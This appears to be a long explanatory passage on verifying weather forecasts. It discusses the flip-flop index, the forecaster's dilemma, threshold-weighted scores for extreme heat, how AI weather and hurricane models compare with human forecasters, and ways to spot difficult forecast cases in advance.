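Accuracy isn't the forecasters' only concern about automation. In 2019 Griffiths and three colleagues introduced a measure of how much forecasts jump about, in *Flip-Flop Index*. Forecasters had told them that they were reluctant to change a forecast if they might have to change it back, and that they avoided automated guidance because they thought it unstable. The index takes successive forecasts f₁ to fₙ for the same day and adds up all the changes between them. It then subtracts the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest forecast, and divides by n − 2:

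index = [Σ |fᵢ − fᵢ₊₁| − (highest − lowest)] / (n − 2)

The Bureau now shares Jive's measures through an open-source library called scores, whose documentation page *Flip-Flop Index* has a worked example. A week before the event the forecast is 28 °C, and the daily updates are 25, 26, 20, 18, 23 and 21 °C. The sizes of the changes add up to 19 °C and the range is 10 °C, so the index is (19 − 10) / 5 = 1.8 °C. A forecast that falls steadily from 28 to 21 °C scores zero because it never reverses direction.

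Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021), in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*, also give the index a practical meaning, using the example of someone who will have a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40 percent and otherwise go to a museum. If three successive forecasts give 30, 50 and 35 percent, this person switches to the museum and then back to the picnic, as does everyone whose limit lies between 35 and 50 percent. The index for the three forecasts is 15, the width of that band.

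Griffiths and colleagues adapted the index to wind direction, where 350° and 10° are close together, and compared official forecasts with the Bureau's consensus blend in southern Australia in the winter of 2020. Over the last three daily forecasts before the event, the index rarely exceeded 30° for either, but it did so more often for the official forecasts (2.5 percent of cases) than for the blend (0.5 percent). The blend was also slightly more accurate at these short lead times. The forecasters' fear of unstable guidance was therefore mistaken in this case, and their own edits probably caused some of the instability.

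Göcke and colleagues applied a version of this index to surface forecasts for April 2026 and found AICON more consistent than ICON. Unlike the Bureau's version, theirs depends on the eventual outcome, so the German and Australian values are not directly comparable.

The Australian index ignores the outcome, so it doesn't measure whether a forecast is good. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on forecast stability, illustrates this with a sequence that looks stable while drifting steadily away from the truth. The index can also miss changes that bother people. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) reports that forecasters for a heatwave warning service complained that its district forecasts kept flip-flopping at short lead times, but the index showed that flip-flops were rare. The researchers then counted every change of warning category from one day's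 forecast to the next, including those that followed a trend. They found downgrades that cancelled warnings, often at the peak of the warm weather.

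## Testing forecasters and automation in extreme weather

Most comparisons so far average errors over a season or more, and most days in a season are ordinary. Suppose a town has a summer of 90 days, three of them dangerously hot. The automated forecasts have a mean squared error of 4 on the 87 ordinary days and 16 on the three hot ones. The forecasters cut the error on the hot days by three-quarters, to 4, but their small adjustments raise it to 4.4 on the other days. Over the whole summer, the automated forecasts average 4.40 and the official forecasts 4.39. A manager who sees only those two averages will conclude that the forecasters make no difference, and may stop using them even on the hot days, when they greatly improve the forecasts.

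### The forecaster's dilemma

If only the three hot days are scored, a forecaster who knows this can predict extreme heat every day without being penalized for false alarms on mild days. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem and showed how badly it can distort a comparison. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome had a part that a skilled forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. The "perfect" forecaster predicted the knowable part. The "extremist" knew just as much but added 2.5 to every forecast.

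| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's overall error is ten times that of the perfect forecaster, yet he has the lower error on the extreme cases. If a service evaluates forecasts only on days when the outcome exceeded some threshold, the best strategy is to forecast the average of the outcomes above that threshold, however unlikely such an outcome is on the day.

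The public often judges forecasters this way because people mostly ask about a forecast after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the scientists were not acquitted until 2015.

Choosing the days in some other way doesn't necessarily help. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines an agency with a cheap automated system, A, and a costlier system, B, that receives A's forecast before issuing its own. A human forecaster who edits automated guidance is in the same position as B. The agency will shut B down unless B forecasts heavy rain better than A over the next year, and it will score only the hours in which at least one of the two forecasts reaches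 20 mm.

Suppose A forecasts 5 mm and B expects 14 mm. If B honestly forecasts 14, the hour doesn't count. If B forecasts 20, it does, and B will probably win because 20 is closer to 14 than 5 is. The agency could prevent this by scoring only the hours in which A forecasts at least 20 mm, but A's developers could then cap its forecasts at 19.9 mm to avoid the comparison altogether. Even if nobody cheats, selecting hours in these ways can favour a system that tends to forecast too high or too low.

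### A score for errors above a threshold

Taggart, who works at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, keeps every day in the comparison and changes which errors count. His method is easiest to understand through the decisions people make with a forecast. Suppose each user acts if the forecast temperature x exceeds a personal limit θ. One opens a cooling centre at 38 °C and another stops outdoor work at 41 °C. If x and the observed temperature y are on the same side of the limit, the user made the right choice. If the limit lies between them, the user made the wrong one, and Taggart measures the regret by the distance between y and θ. Adding up twice this regret over all possible limits gives the ordinary squared error:

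∫ 2|y − θ| dθ, for θ between x and y, = (y − x)²

To concentrate on dangerous heat, we count only users whose limits are at or above a threshold t. The same sum then gives the threshold-weighted score:

S(x, y) = f(y) − f(x) − f′(x)(y − x), where f(u) = max(u − t, 0)²

Here f′(x), the slope of f at x, is 2 × max(x − t, 0). If the threshold is 40 °C and the temperature reaches 43 °C, a forecast of 38 °C scores 9 − 0 − 0 = 9, and a forecast of 41 °C scores 9 − 1 − 2 × 2 = 4. If the forecast is 41 °C and the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0 − 1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so the score also penalizes false alarms.

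| Forecast (°C) | Observed (°C) | Squared error | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 43 | 25 | 9 |
| 41 | 43 | 4 | 4 |
| 41 | 38 | 9 | 5 |
| 38 | 41 | 9 | 1 |
| 33 | 36 | 9 | 0 |

The last three forecasts are all wrong by three degrees, but the penalty for the false alarm is five times the penalty for the miss, and the error on the mild day has no penalty. When the forecast and the observation are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides, the penalty for a false alarm is always three times the penalty for a miss. For example, if the forecast is 41 °C and the temperature reaches 39 °C, users with limits between 40 and 41 °C act needlessly, and the temperature falls one to two degrees short of their limits. If the forecast is 39 °C and the temperature reaches 41 °C, the same users fail to act, but the temperature passes their limits by at most one degree.

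This might seem to encourage forecasters to play down the heat, but it doesn't. If the possible temperatures have an average of μ, the expected score is:

E f(Y) − f(x) − f′(x)(μ − x)

Forecasting x instead of μ therefore adds f(μ) − f(x) − f′(x)(μ − x) to the expected score. This amount is never negative, because f curves upward and so never falls below its tangents, which means no forecast has a better expected score than the average. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general rule that only scores of this form, with some upward-curving f, reward an honest forecast of the average.

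The score has two limitations. When μ is below the threshold, every forecast up to the threshold has the same expected score, so a service still needs the ordinary score to judge mild days. The derivation assumes that a degree of regret is equally bad whether someone acted needlessly or failed to act, which is doubtful for deadly heat. Taggart's method also works for forecasts that deliberately aim high or low, such as a value that the temperature should exceed only one time in ten, but the service must request such a forecast in advance.

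A simulation by Taggart shows how the method could help divide the work. He generated 10,000 forecasts from each of two systems and found mean squared errors of 4.14 and 4.02, too close to tell apart. He then split each error into a part below a threshold of 10 and a part above it. The first system was much better below the threshold (0.61 against 2.65), and the second was much better above it (1.36 against 3.53). He therefore suggests using the first system when both forecasts are below 10, the second when both are above, and the average when they fall on opposite sides.

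### The Black Summer test

By Australia's Black Summer of 2019–20, the Bureau's forecasters based their public temperature forecasts mainly on automated guidance. They still adjusted this guidance when they expected extreme heat, and they believed this improved the forecasts. The Bureau's scientists could not test that belief with their ordinary statistics, so they developed the threshold-weighted score and added it to the Jive dashboards.

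Loveday and colleagues compared official and automated forecasts of daily maximum temperature at land-based automatic weather stations across Australia from December 2019 to February 2020. The two sets of forecasts differed little in ordinary mean squared error. The weighted score counted errors above the 97th percentile of each station's usual temperatures, so the threshold for extreme heat was higher in a desert town than on a cool coast. On this score, the forecasters added about one lead day of skill at short range, and the improvement was statistically significant one, two and three days ahead.

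The forecasters were therefore right about their own work, although the usual statistic had not shown it. They could not have achieved this result by raising every forecast, because the false alarms would have counted against them. They might have achieved it by adding a degree or two whenever the automated forecast was already very hot, if the guidance was regularly too cool on such days, but software could do that too. The Bureau asked forecasters how they improved the guidance for winds on high mountain peaks, wrote their techniques into software and tested it on the summer of 2017–18. The software did better than the official forecasts five to seven days ahead. The Black Summer comparison did not include a simple automatic correction of this kind, so we cannot tell how much of the gain required a person.

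The result also comes from only one season and one weather element, and the guidance tested was the Bureau's old consensus blend. The result agrees with Novak and colleagues' finding that forecasters' rare large changes helped more than their frequent small ones, but that study also tested older guidance. Neither study shows whether forecasters would still improve today's forecasts of extreme heat.

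### Whether blends flatten extremes

Many forecasters would have expected the Black Summer result, because they distrust consensus blends in dangerous weather. Just and Foley describe a common complaint in Australia and the United States that blends do well in the long run, but averaging may remove the events that matter most. They reply that a blend keeps an extreme if the models agree on it.

Blending forecasts works well when the models agree, but it can hide an extreme when they don't. If three equally weighted models forecast 43, 44 and 45 °C, the blend gives 44 °C, which is close to all three. If they forecast 37, 38 and 45 °C, the blend gives 40 °C, and anyone who sees only that number won't know that one model forecast 45 °C. A blend can also hide extreme rain when the models agree on the amount but not on where or when it will fall. If three models each put 90 mm in a different valley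 and leave the other two dry, the blend gives all three valleys 30 mm.

Just and Foley's reply is therefore correct, but it covers only the cases in which the models agree. When they disagree, 40 °C may still be the best single estimate, and a forecaster who replaces it with 45 °C is relying on two of the three models being wrong. The forecaster can better preserve the warning by publishing a probability, such as a one-in-three chance of 45 °C if the models are equally credible. Even when the models agree, they may all predict temperatures that are too low in extreme heat, and averaging them won't fix a shared error.

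### AI models and record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Training on squared error can flatten an AI model's extremes even without blending. The developers of AICON first tried training it on eight successive three-hour steps, a common way to improve accuracy at longer range. Göcke and colleagues found that this suppressed small-scale weather features, so they went back to training on one step at a time.

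Studies of AI models in extreme weather have reached conflicting conclusions. In 2024, Olivetti and Messori found AI models slightly better than physics-based models on the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind events. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found them worse at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Both studies scored only the cases in which an extreme had occurred, the practice that creates the forecaster's dilemma.

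Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how much such results depend on the choice of score. They compared three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The forecasts started at 708 times in 2022, a year that was not in any of the AI models' training data, and ran up to ten days ahead. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same place in the same month between 1979 and 2017.

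The physics-based model, HRES, usually did best when the scoring covered only the weather records that occurred. The AI models generally did better on threshold-weighted scores that included every case. They predicted records too rarely, so most of their penalty came from misses, while HRES predicted records more often and was penalised mostly for false alarms. Biegert and colleagues point out that the threshold-weighted squared error may favour AI models because it rewards forecasts of the average, which AI models are often trained to produce.

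To allow for this, they also used a method that first converts each model's forecasts into well-calibrated probabilities. They found that most of the differences between the models came from calibration rather than from how well their forecasts distinguished coming records from ordinary days. This matters for a weather service because calibration is easier to fix. Statistical correction can add two degrees to the forecasts of a model that reliably runs two degrees too cool before record heat, but it can't predict a record if the model's forecasts give no sign of one.

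Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing HRES with a single AI forecast is inherently unfair. HRES represents one way the weather could develop, which may include an extreme, while the AI forecast estimates the average of many possible developments. For heat over land in 2022, they instead compared ensembles from two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it, which is closer to what a weather service would issue.

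For record-breaking heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of the raw physics-based ensemble by 24 percent, WeatherGen by 21 percent and statistical correction by 14 percent. At the lead times tested, between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the raw ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. During the heatwave of July 2022, for example, every raw ensemble forecast for London was too cool 84 hours ahead.

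Statistical correction cut that share to between 9 and 16 percent, about as low as for the AI ensembles. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. In its three-day forecasts, records occurred only 72 percent as often as predicted, compared with about 97 percent for WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles therefore outperformed even corrected physics-based forecasts, and Wessel and colleagues confirmed the result with station observations. The evidence about heat is strong but covers only one year.

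The evidence on wind is less favourable to AI. Biegert and colleagues' ranking for record winds changes with the score used, and they cite several studies in which AI models persistently underestimated peak winds in storms. AICON also underestimates them. Wessel and colleagues did not test wind, so their result for heat does not show that AI ensembles have solved this problem.

There is even less evidence on heavy rain. Biegert and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues did not test it. Earlier results on atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain, vary with the score used. Taggart applied his method to daily rain at one Sydney station from July 2018 to June 2020 and compared the Bureau's consensus blend with another of its forecast systems. On heavy rain, the other system's forecasts of the expected amount were better than the blend's one and two days ahead,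 but its forecasts that deliberately aimed low were worse one day ahead. Taggart doesn't say what part forecasters played in that system, so this is weak evidence of human skill. It does show that which system is better can depend on the type of forecast a user needs, even when the rain and the threshold are the same.

### Forecasters and AI on hurricane tracks and intensity

Neither of the two studies of records in 2022 included human forecasters, but the US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasters with models every year. Every six hours, it issues an official forecast of each storm's position and maximum wind, up to five days ahead. In 2025 it began using AI models in its operations, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares official forecasts and models on the same storms at the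 same times. If a model run finishes too late for the forecasters to use, the Center substitutes an earlier run and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. This removes much of the unfair timing that complicates older comparisons.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled for this year's season up to 6 September.

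| Season and region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly ahead of forecasters up to three days out | Forecasters ahead at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about level with DeepMind |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind ahead from two to five days out | Forecasters among the best, but corrected blends ahead at some lead times |
| Atlantic, eastern and central Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | DeepMind ahead, by up to 30% at five days | DeepMind about level with forecasters, one corrected blend ahead |

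In 2025, the forecasters could see DeepMind's output before issuing their own forecasts, so the table doesn't show how they would have done without it. Their departures from DeepMind's track forecasts made the official forecast worse on average at many lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters set accuracy records for most lead times from one to five days, but DeepMind's forecasts were still more accurate from the second day on.

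DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic in 2025 was slight, and the sample was small. The Center issued only 240 forecasts there that year, for 13 storms, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The 2026 lead is larger, but it comes from a partial season in which no Atlantic hurricane had yet formed.

The official forecasts also beat the main consensus blends on track in the Atlantic in 2025, but this may reflect better information rather than better human judgement. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, the Center did not add DeepMind's model to some of its blends until 2026, so forecasters who leaned toward the model in 2025 could beat a blend that lacked it. Comparing the official forecasts with the updated blends over a full season would better show what people add.

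The official records also don't show how much AI has helped the forecasters. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that official Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than ever before at every lead time in 2024, the year before the Center adopted the new AI models. AI therefore can't be credited with every recent improvement. The official forecasts set no Atlantic accuracy records in 2025, when forecasters had AI guidance, but storms differ too much from year to year to conclude that AI made the forecasts worse.

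Forecasters have done better against automation on intensity, which is harder to predict. The 2025 Atlantic season was especially difficult. It had three hurricanes of Category 5, the strongest class, and 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts correctly predicted more episodes of rapid intensification than the models did, and they had the highest threat score (also called the *critical success index*).

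This result is encouraging for the forecasters, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The index counts false alarms only for storms that intensified rapidly at some point. Most of the three-year period also came before DeepMind's model was available, so the result can't show that people predict rapid intensification better than the model does.

DeepMind's success does not carry over to every AI model. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane intensity less accurately than a simple forecast based on past storms. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season, but it applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the ensemble that hurricane forecasters rely on.

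News coverage tends to focus on individual storms, which raises the forecaster's dilemma again. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica at Category 5. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that about three days before the hurricane hit, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that it would intensify rapidly. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes how, a year later, the same company's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana. Both forecasts were valuable, but a model that exaggerated every storm would also have looked good on Melissa. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, told Freedman that performance over a whole season matters more than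 performance in one storm.

For Isaias, National Hurricane Center forecasters followed DeepMind's model closely from the first advisory. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, explains in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* that the AI models had proved reliable and changed less from run to run than the physics-based ones. The forecasters decided which model to trust and did not have to redraw the track from scratch.

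AI models are not always steady. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts jumped about before settling on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved east gradually. DeepMind had the smaller average error, but Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials have to plan evacuations around them. Part of DeepMind's lead in track accuracy may therefore come from the forecasters' deliberate choice to favor steadiness, which average track error does not measure.

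## Recognising a difficult case before the weather happens

A service that wants its forecasters to work on the hard cases has to recognise those cases by the time it issues the forecast. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* illustrates the problem with two imaginary forecasters who edit the American MOS temperatures of 1993. One moves nearly every forecast by 1 °F in the right direction. The other changes a forecast only when MOS is more than 10 °F wrong, and then gets the temperature exactly right. The first cuts the root-mean-square error by 17.4 percent and the second by only 11.1 percent, although only the second has done anything useful. But the second forecaster has to recognise those few bad forecasts in advance. The essay therefore suggests testing forecasters first on how well they recognise the days when they can add value, and then on how well they forecast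 those days.

Dangerous weather can be easy to forecast. In early August 2010, temperatures around Dallas reached 100 °F (38 °C) or more day after day under a stationary high. Estupiñán, a training officer at the National Weather Service, uses this period in a lesson for forecasters as an example of a forecast that needs very little work. A forecaster could repeat the previous day's temperatures, or lower the MOS temperatures slightly because they had been running too warm. A method for identifying difficult cases should not flag those days, even though the heat was dangerous.

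### Lead time

The simplest sign is how far ahead the forecast looks. Far enough ahead, a model still produces realistic weather, but it has no connection with the weather that will occur. If forecast and observation both vary around the seasonal average with a variance of σ², the expected squared error is:

E(f − o)² = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Forecasting the seasonal average every day would give only σ². At that range, an automated forecast taken straight from one model run is worse than the seasonal average, but a forecaster can do little except use the average instead, which software can also do.

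Forecasts with the same lead time can differ in difficulty, so lead time alone is not enough to identify the difficult cases. A six-day forecast in the middle of a settled spell may be more reliable than a two-day forecast of a front. If a service sent its forecasters everything beyond day four, they would receive many easy cases and many that nobody can improve.

### Ensemble spread and error

Ensemble spread does vary from day to day. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the M forecasts in the ensemble, known as its members, around their average f̄:

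spread = √[ Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² / (M − 1) ]

Suppose the observed temperature behaves like one more member, drawn from the same range of possibilities with variance σ². The expected squared error of the ensemble average is then:

E(f̄ − o)² = σ² (1 + 1/M)

With 50 members this is almost exactly the square of the spread, so over many forecasts the typical error should equal the spread.

The spread of an ensemble indicates the odds of a large error, but it may not match the error on a single day. If the spread is 2 °C and errors follow a normal curve, the ensemble average will still be within 1 °C of the truth on 38 percent of such days. If the spread is 1 °C, the error will exceed 2 °C about one day in twenty. A service that flags wide spread will therefore always flag many forecasts that turn out well and miss some that turn out badly, even with a perfect ensemble.

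Real ensembles are not perfect, because their members usually share one model. If that model has an error of b in today's weather, every member has it:

E(f̄ − o)² = b² + σ² (1 + 1/M)

The spread measures only σ, the differences between ensemble members, so it misses any error they share. With a shared error of 5 °C and a spread of 1 °C, the typical error is five times what a forecaster would expect from the spread. This could happen in a situation Estupiñán describes, when a strong westerly wind crosses the Appalachians. The air warms as it sinks on the eastern side, but the models do not mix the lowest layer of air enough to capture that warmth. Every member of an ensemble built on such a model would be too cool, and the spread would be no larger than usual.

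Wessel and colleagues found that the spread of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was too narrow for land temperatures in 2022. It was only 0.65 to 0.7 times the ensemble's error at short lead times, and about 0.88 times at five days. The problem was therefore worst at short range, where a forecaster would be most inclined to trust a narrow spread. The temperature was also above every member far more often than below every member, and underestimating the temperature is the error that matters in a heatwave.

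A forecasting service can use past errors to correct the spread of its forecasts. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *配信資料に関する仕様 No.11401* (2020), a specification for its weekly forecasts, describes a temperature range that should contain the observed value 80 percent of the time. In a check on maximum temperatures at 11 stations from 2006 to 2009, the ranges contained it 82 percent of the time overall. The widest ranges, seven or eight degrees in total, contained it 84.1 percent of the time. The narrowest, two degrees in total, contained it 76.7 percent of the time, so the ranges for the forecasts that looked safest were still slightly too narrow after the correction.

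An ensemble whose spread is too small can still rank cases correctly by their likely error. *Generative ensemble deep learning severe weather prediction from a deterministic convection-allowing model* (2023) reports spreads that were typically too narrow for the errors, yet the average error fell as the researchers removed the most uncertain cases. A service that sends forecasters the fifth of its forecasts with the widest spread needs only this ranking. To know how many serious errors remain in the other four-fifths, it also needs accurate spreads. Neither the ranking nor the spread reveals an error that all the members share, so the Appalachian forecast would rank among the safest of the day.

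### Spread in AI ensembles

In physics-based models, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow over time, which is known as the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that the physics-based models tested, including the German ICON, reproduced this growth from extremely small differences, while none of the AI models did. With larger starting differences, the two kinds of model behaved alike for several days. An AI ensemble made by changing the starting conditions very slightly would therefore produce much too narrow a range of forecasts.

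ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes another way to create spread. ECMWF injects random noise into its AI ensemble model during training, and the model learns to turn the noise into realistic uncertainty about the coming weather. Fresh noise then produces a different forecast for each member. ECMWF put the second version of this ensemble into operation on 12 May 2026.

The way an ensemble's starting conditions are disturbed affects which cases look hard. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) tested several AI models and several ways of disturbing their starting conditions. Accuracy depended almost entirely on the model, but the disturbance had a larger effect on the spread, particularly at short lead times. Two versions of one AI model could therefore be about equally accurate but differ in spread, and so in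 how much work they appear to leave for forecasters. A service has to reset its threshold for a "wide" spread whenever it changes the ensemble.

In the two AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested, the spread matched the error well whether it was narrow or wide, except that WeatherGen's large spreads slightly understated its errors. This is the best recent evidence that a service could use an AI model's own uncertainty to find hard cases, but it covers only temperature in one year. ECMWF reports that before extreme rain in the Italian Alps in April 2025, its physics-based and AI ensembles both gave early signs that an extreme was possible. Both predicted too little rain, the AI ensemble by more, so a forecaster could have used them as a warning but should not have relied on the amounts they predicted.

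### Disagreement between models and between runs

Comparing separately built models can reveal an error that all the members of one ensemble share. The service corrects each model's forecast for its usual error and takes the standard deviation of the corrected forecasts, or compares the maps side by side.

Estupiñán's lesson includes a case from 14 January 2010 in southern Texas. GFS and NAM forecast rain over land that evening, while a third American model, RUC, kept most of it at sea. A forecaster who compared them would have known that the location was uncertain, but the guidance as a whole pointed to light or moderate rain. Observations that afternoon showed a sharp contrast between moist and dry air, with unstable air above it. Thunderstorms formed there, and the rain was much heavier than the models had suggested. The disagreement drew attention to the rain's location, but the larger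 error came from the models' shared difficulty in triggering thunderstorms.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share parts. AICON depends on ICON's analysis, so that analysis may be wrong even when both give the same forecast.

Forecasters also watch how a forecast changes from one run to the next. Two rules of thumb are that a trend across successive runs will continue and that steady forecasts are accurate. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, tested both on temperature forecasts for 2,070 winter days over 23 years, all from one unchanged version of an American model. Extending the trend had little value, and the size of the changes between runs was only a weak guide to accuracy. The model was far coarser than today's, so the result needs repeating. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about trusting AI hurricane forecasts merely because they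 are steadier from run to run.

The Japan Meteorological Agency makes more limited use of changes between runs. Its weekly forecast gives each day a reliability class for the forecast of rain or no rain. A day starts in class A if the chance of rain is below 30 or above 70 percent, in class C if it is between 45 and 55 percent, and in class B otherwise. The agency then lowers the class if the chance of rain has changed too much since the previous day's forecast, or if past forecasts for that region, season and lead day suggest that the class will soon drop.

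| Class | Rain or no rain correct | Forecast changed the next day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 1% |
| B | 73% | 6% |
| C | 58% | 16% |

These figures cover the five years to December 2014. Class A forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary next-day forecasts, whatever their lead time, so the classes can be used to identify reliable forecasts that could not be identified from lead time alone. The agency publishes the classes for users and does not use them to assign work to forecasters. The classes also don't measure danger, since torrential rain gets an A if it is certain, while drizzle gets a C if a dry day is equally likely.

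### Weather patterns that come before a bust

Meteorologists call a sudden collapse in accuracy a forecast *bust*. *Characteristics of Occasional Poor Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues, 2013) examines busts in ECMWF's six-day forecasts. An earlier newsletter version, *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012), defines a bust using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up, which marks the highs and lows that steer the weather. A forecast is a bust if its root-mean-square error over Europe exceeds 60 metres and its map of departures from normal has a correlation below 40 percent with the observed map. In the spring of 2011 the correlation was usually about 80 percent. Around 10 April that year it collapsed at all five of the leading forecast centres compared, so disagreement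 between them would have been a poor guide to whether a bust was coming.

ECMWF's operational busts fell from around 70 in 1990 to around five in 2011, too few to study. The researchers therefore used past forecasts made with one fixed version of the model and averaged the starting conditions of the 584 busts they found between 1989 and 2010. The clearest features were a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains and, to its east, warm, moist air that favoured thunderstorms. Large thunderstorm clusters there seem to slow the trough's movement eastward, and small errors in how a model simulates them can grow as they cross the Atlantic to Europe.

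The researchers found the pattern in the conditions before 584 failures, so they used later forecasts to test whether it predicted new ones. From November 2010 to March 2012, the pattern was present at 84 forecast start times. Errors six days later were about 30 percent larger than usual over Western Europe. The ensemble's spread rose too, especially around Iceland, though Rodwell could not tell whether it rose enough to match the error.

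A 30 percent larger error justifies a closer look but doesn't identify a bust. The pattern was present at about one in twelve of the ensemble's nearly 1,000 starts in that period. Only a handful of busts occurred, so most of the flagged forecasts must have been adequate.

*Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) sorts forecasts for 1979 to 2023 by *weather regime*, a large-scale arrangement of highs and lows that tends to persist. Poor forecasts were more common in cyclonic regimes, in which low pressure dominates, and in long periods with no clear regime. Good forecasts were associated with a blocking high over Scandinavia, but Rodwell found a high over northern Europe at the end of many busts.

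The two findings probably concern different stages of the same weather. Rodwell cites earlier work in which ensemble spread increased a few days before a European block formed, while in the 2026 study conditions were favourable when a forecast started early in a regime's life. About 60 percent of both the poor and the good forecasts included a change of regime, but the change came later in the poor ones. Forecasting can be very hard when a block may or may not form next week and easy once it is in place, so a list of "difficult regimes" that ignored this difference would misdirect forecasters.

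Difficult patterns also differ by season. Moist air ahead of a Rockies trough is mainly a spring problem. *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026) cites a peak in European busts in September and October, when tropical cyclones that curve out of the tropics can disturb the flow downstream. Busts have become rarer as models and observations have improved, so a service has to keep checking whether an old pattern is still hard to forecast.

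### Rare weather is a separate matter

ECMWF's *Extreme Forecast Index* is an established operational alarm, but it measures how unusual the forecast weather is, not how likely the forecast is to be wrong. Tsonevsky (2018), in *Extreme Forecast Index (EFI)*, explains the calculation. ECMWF first runs its current model on the past 20 years to find out what the model normally predicts for each place and time of year. Let F(p) be the fraction of today's ensemble below the value that a fraction p of those past forecasts fall below. Then:

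EFI = (2/π) ∫ (p − F(p)) / √[p(1 − p)] dp, for p from 0 to 1

If today's ensemble has the same distribution as the past forecasts, F(p) equals p and the index is 0. If every member is above anything in the past forecasts, F(p) is 0 throughout and the index is 1. The denominator gives extra weight to the two ends of the range. ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index* treats values from 0.5 to 0.8 as a sign of unusual weather and higher values as a sign of very unusual or extreme weather.

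The formula also shows how the index can miss a difficult case. Suppose 30 percent of the members predict record heat and the rest are spread out as usual. F(p) is then 0.7p, and the index is exactly 0.3, well below the level for "unusual". This forecast is difficult and dangerous, but a forecaster using the index alone would overlook it. ECMWF therefore publishes a companion index, the Shift of Tails, which measures how extreme the top tenth of the ensemble is. It also separates an ordinary record from an enormous one, which the main index can't do because it doesn't change with how far members exceed the past extreme.

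An index near 1 often means that the ensemble members agree, and when they do, the forecast may be among the easiest of the week. The weather need not be dangerous either. Tsonevsky gives the example of 2 mm of rain in a desert. He also points out that the index does not take into account whether the ground is already soaked, which makes heavy rain more harmful.

### Unfamiliar input, terrain and missing observations

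An AI weather model may fail when it starts from conditions unlike those it was trained on. For example, ECMWF improved the method that produces its analysis, but starting its AI model from the more accurate analysis made the forecasts significantly worse (ECMWF, 2026). The forecasts recovered only after the developers retrained the model on the new analyses.

A forecaster can't count on seeing such a failure on the map. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025), researchers gave FourCastNetv2, an AI model, random numbers instead of a real atmosphere. Within 84 hours, its forecasts of sea-level pressure had settled into coherent patterns. Surface pressure, another variable, stayed visibly random, so checking several fields would have exposed the problem, while checking only sea-level pressure would not.

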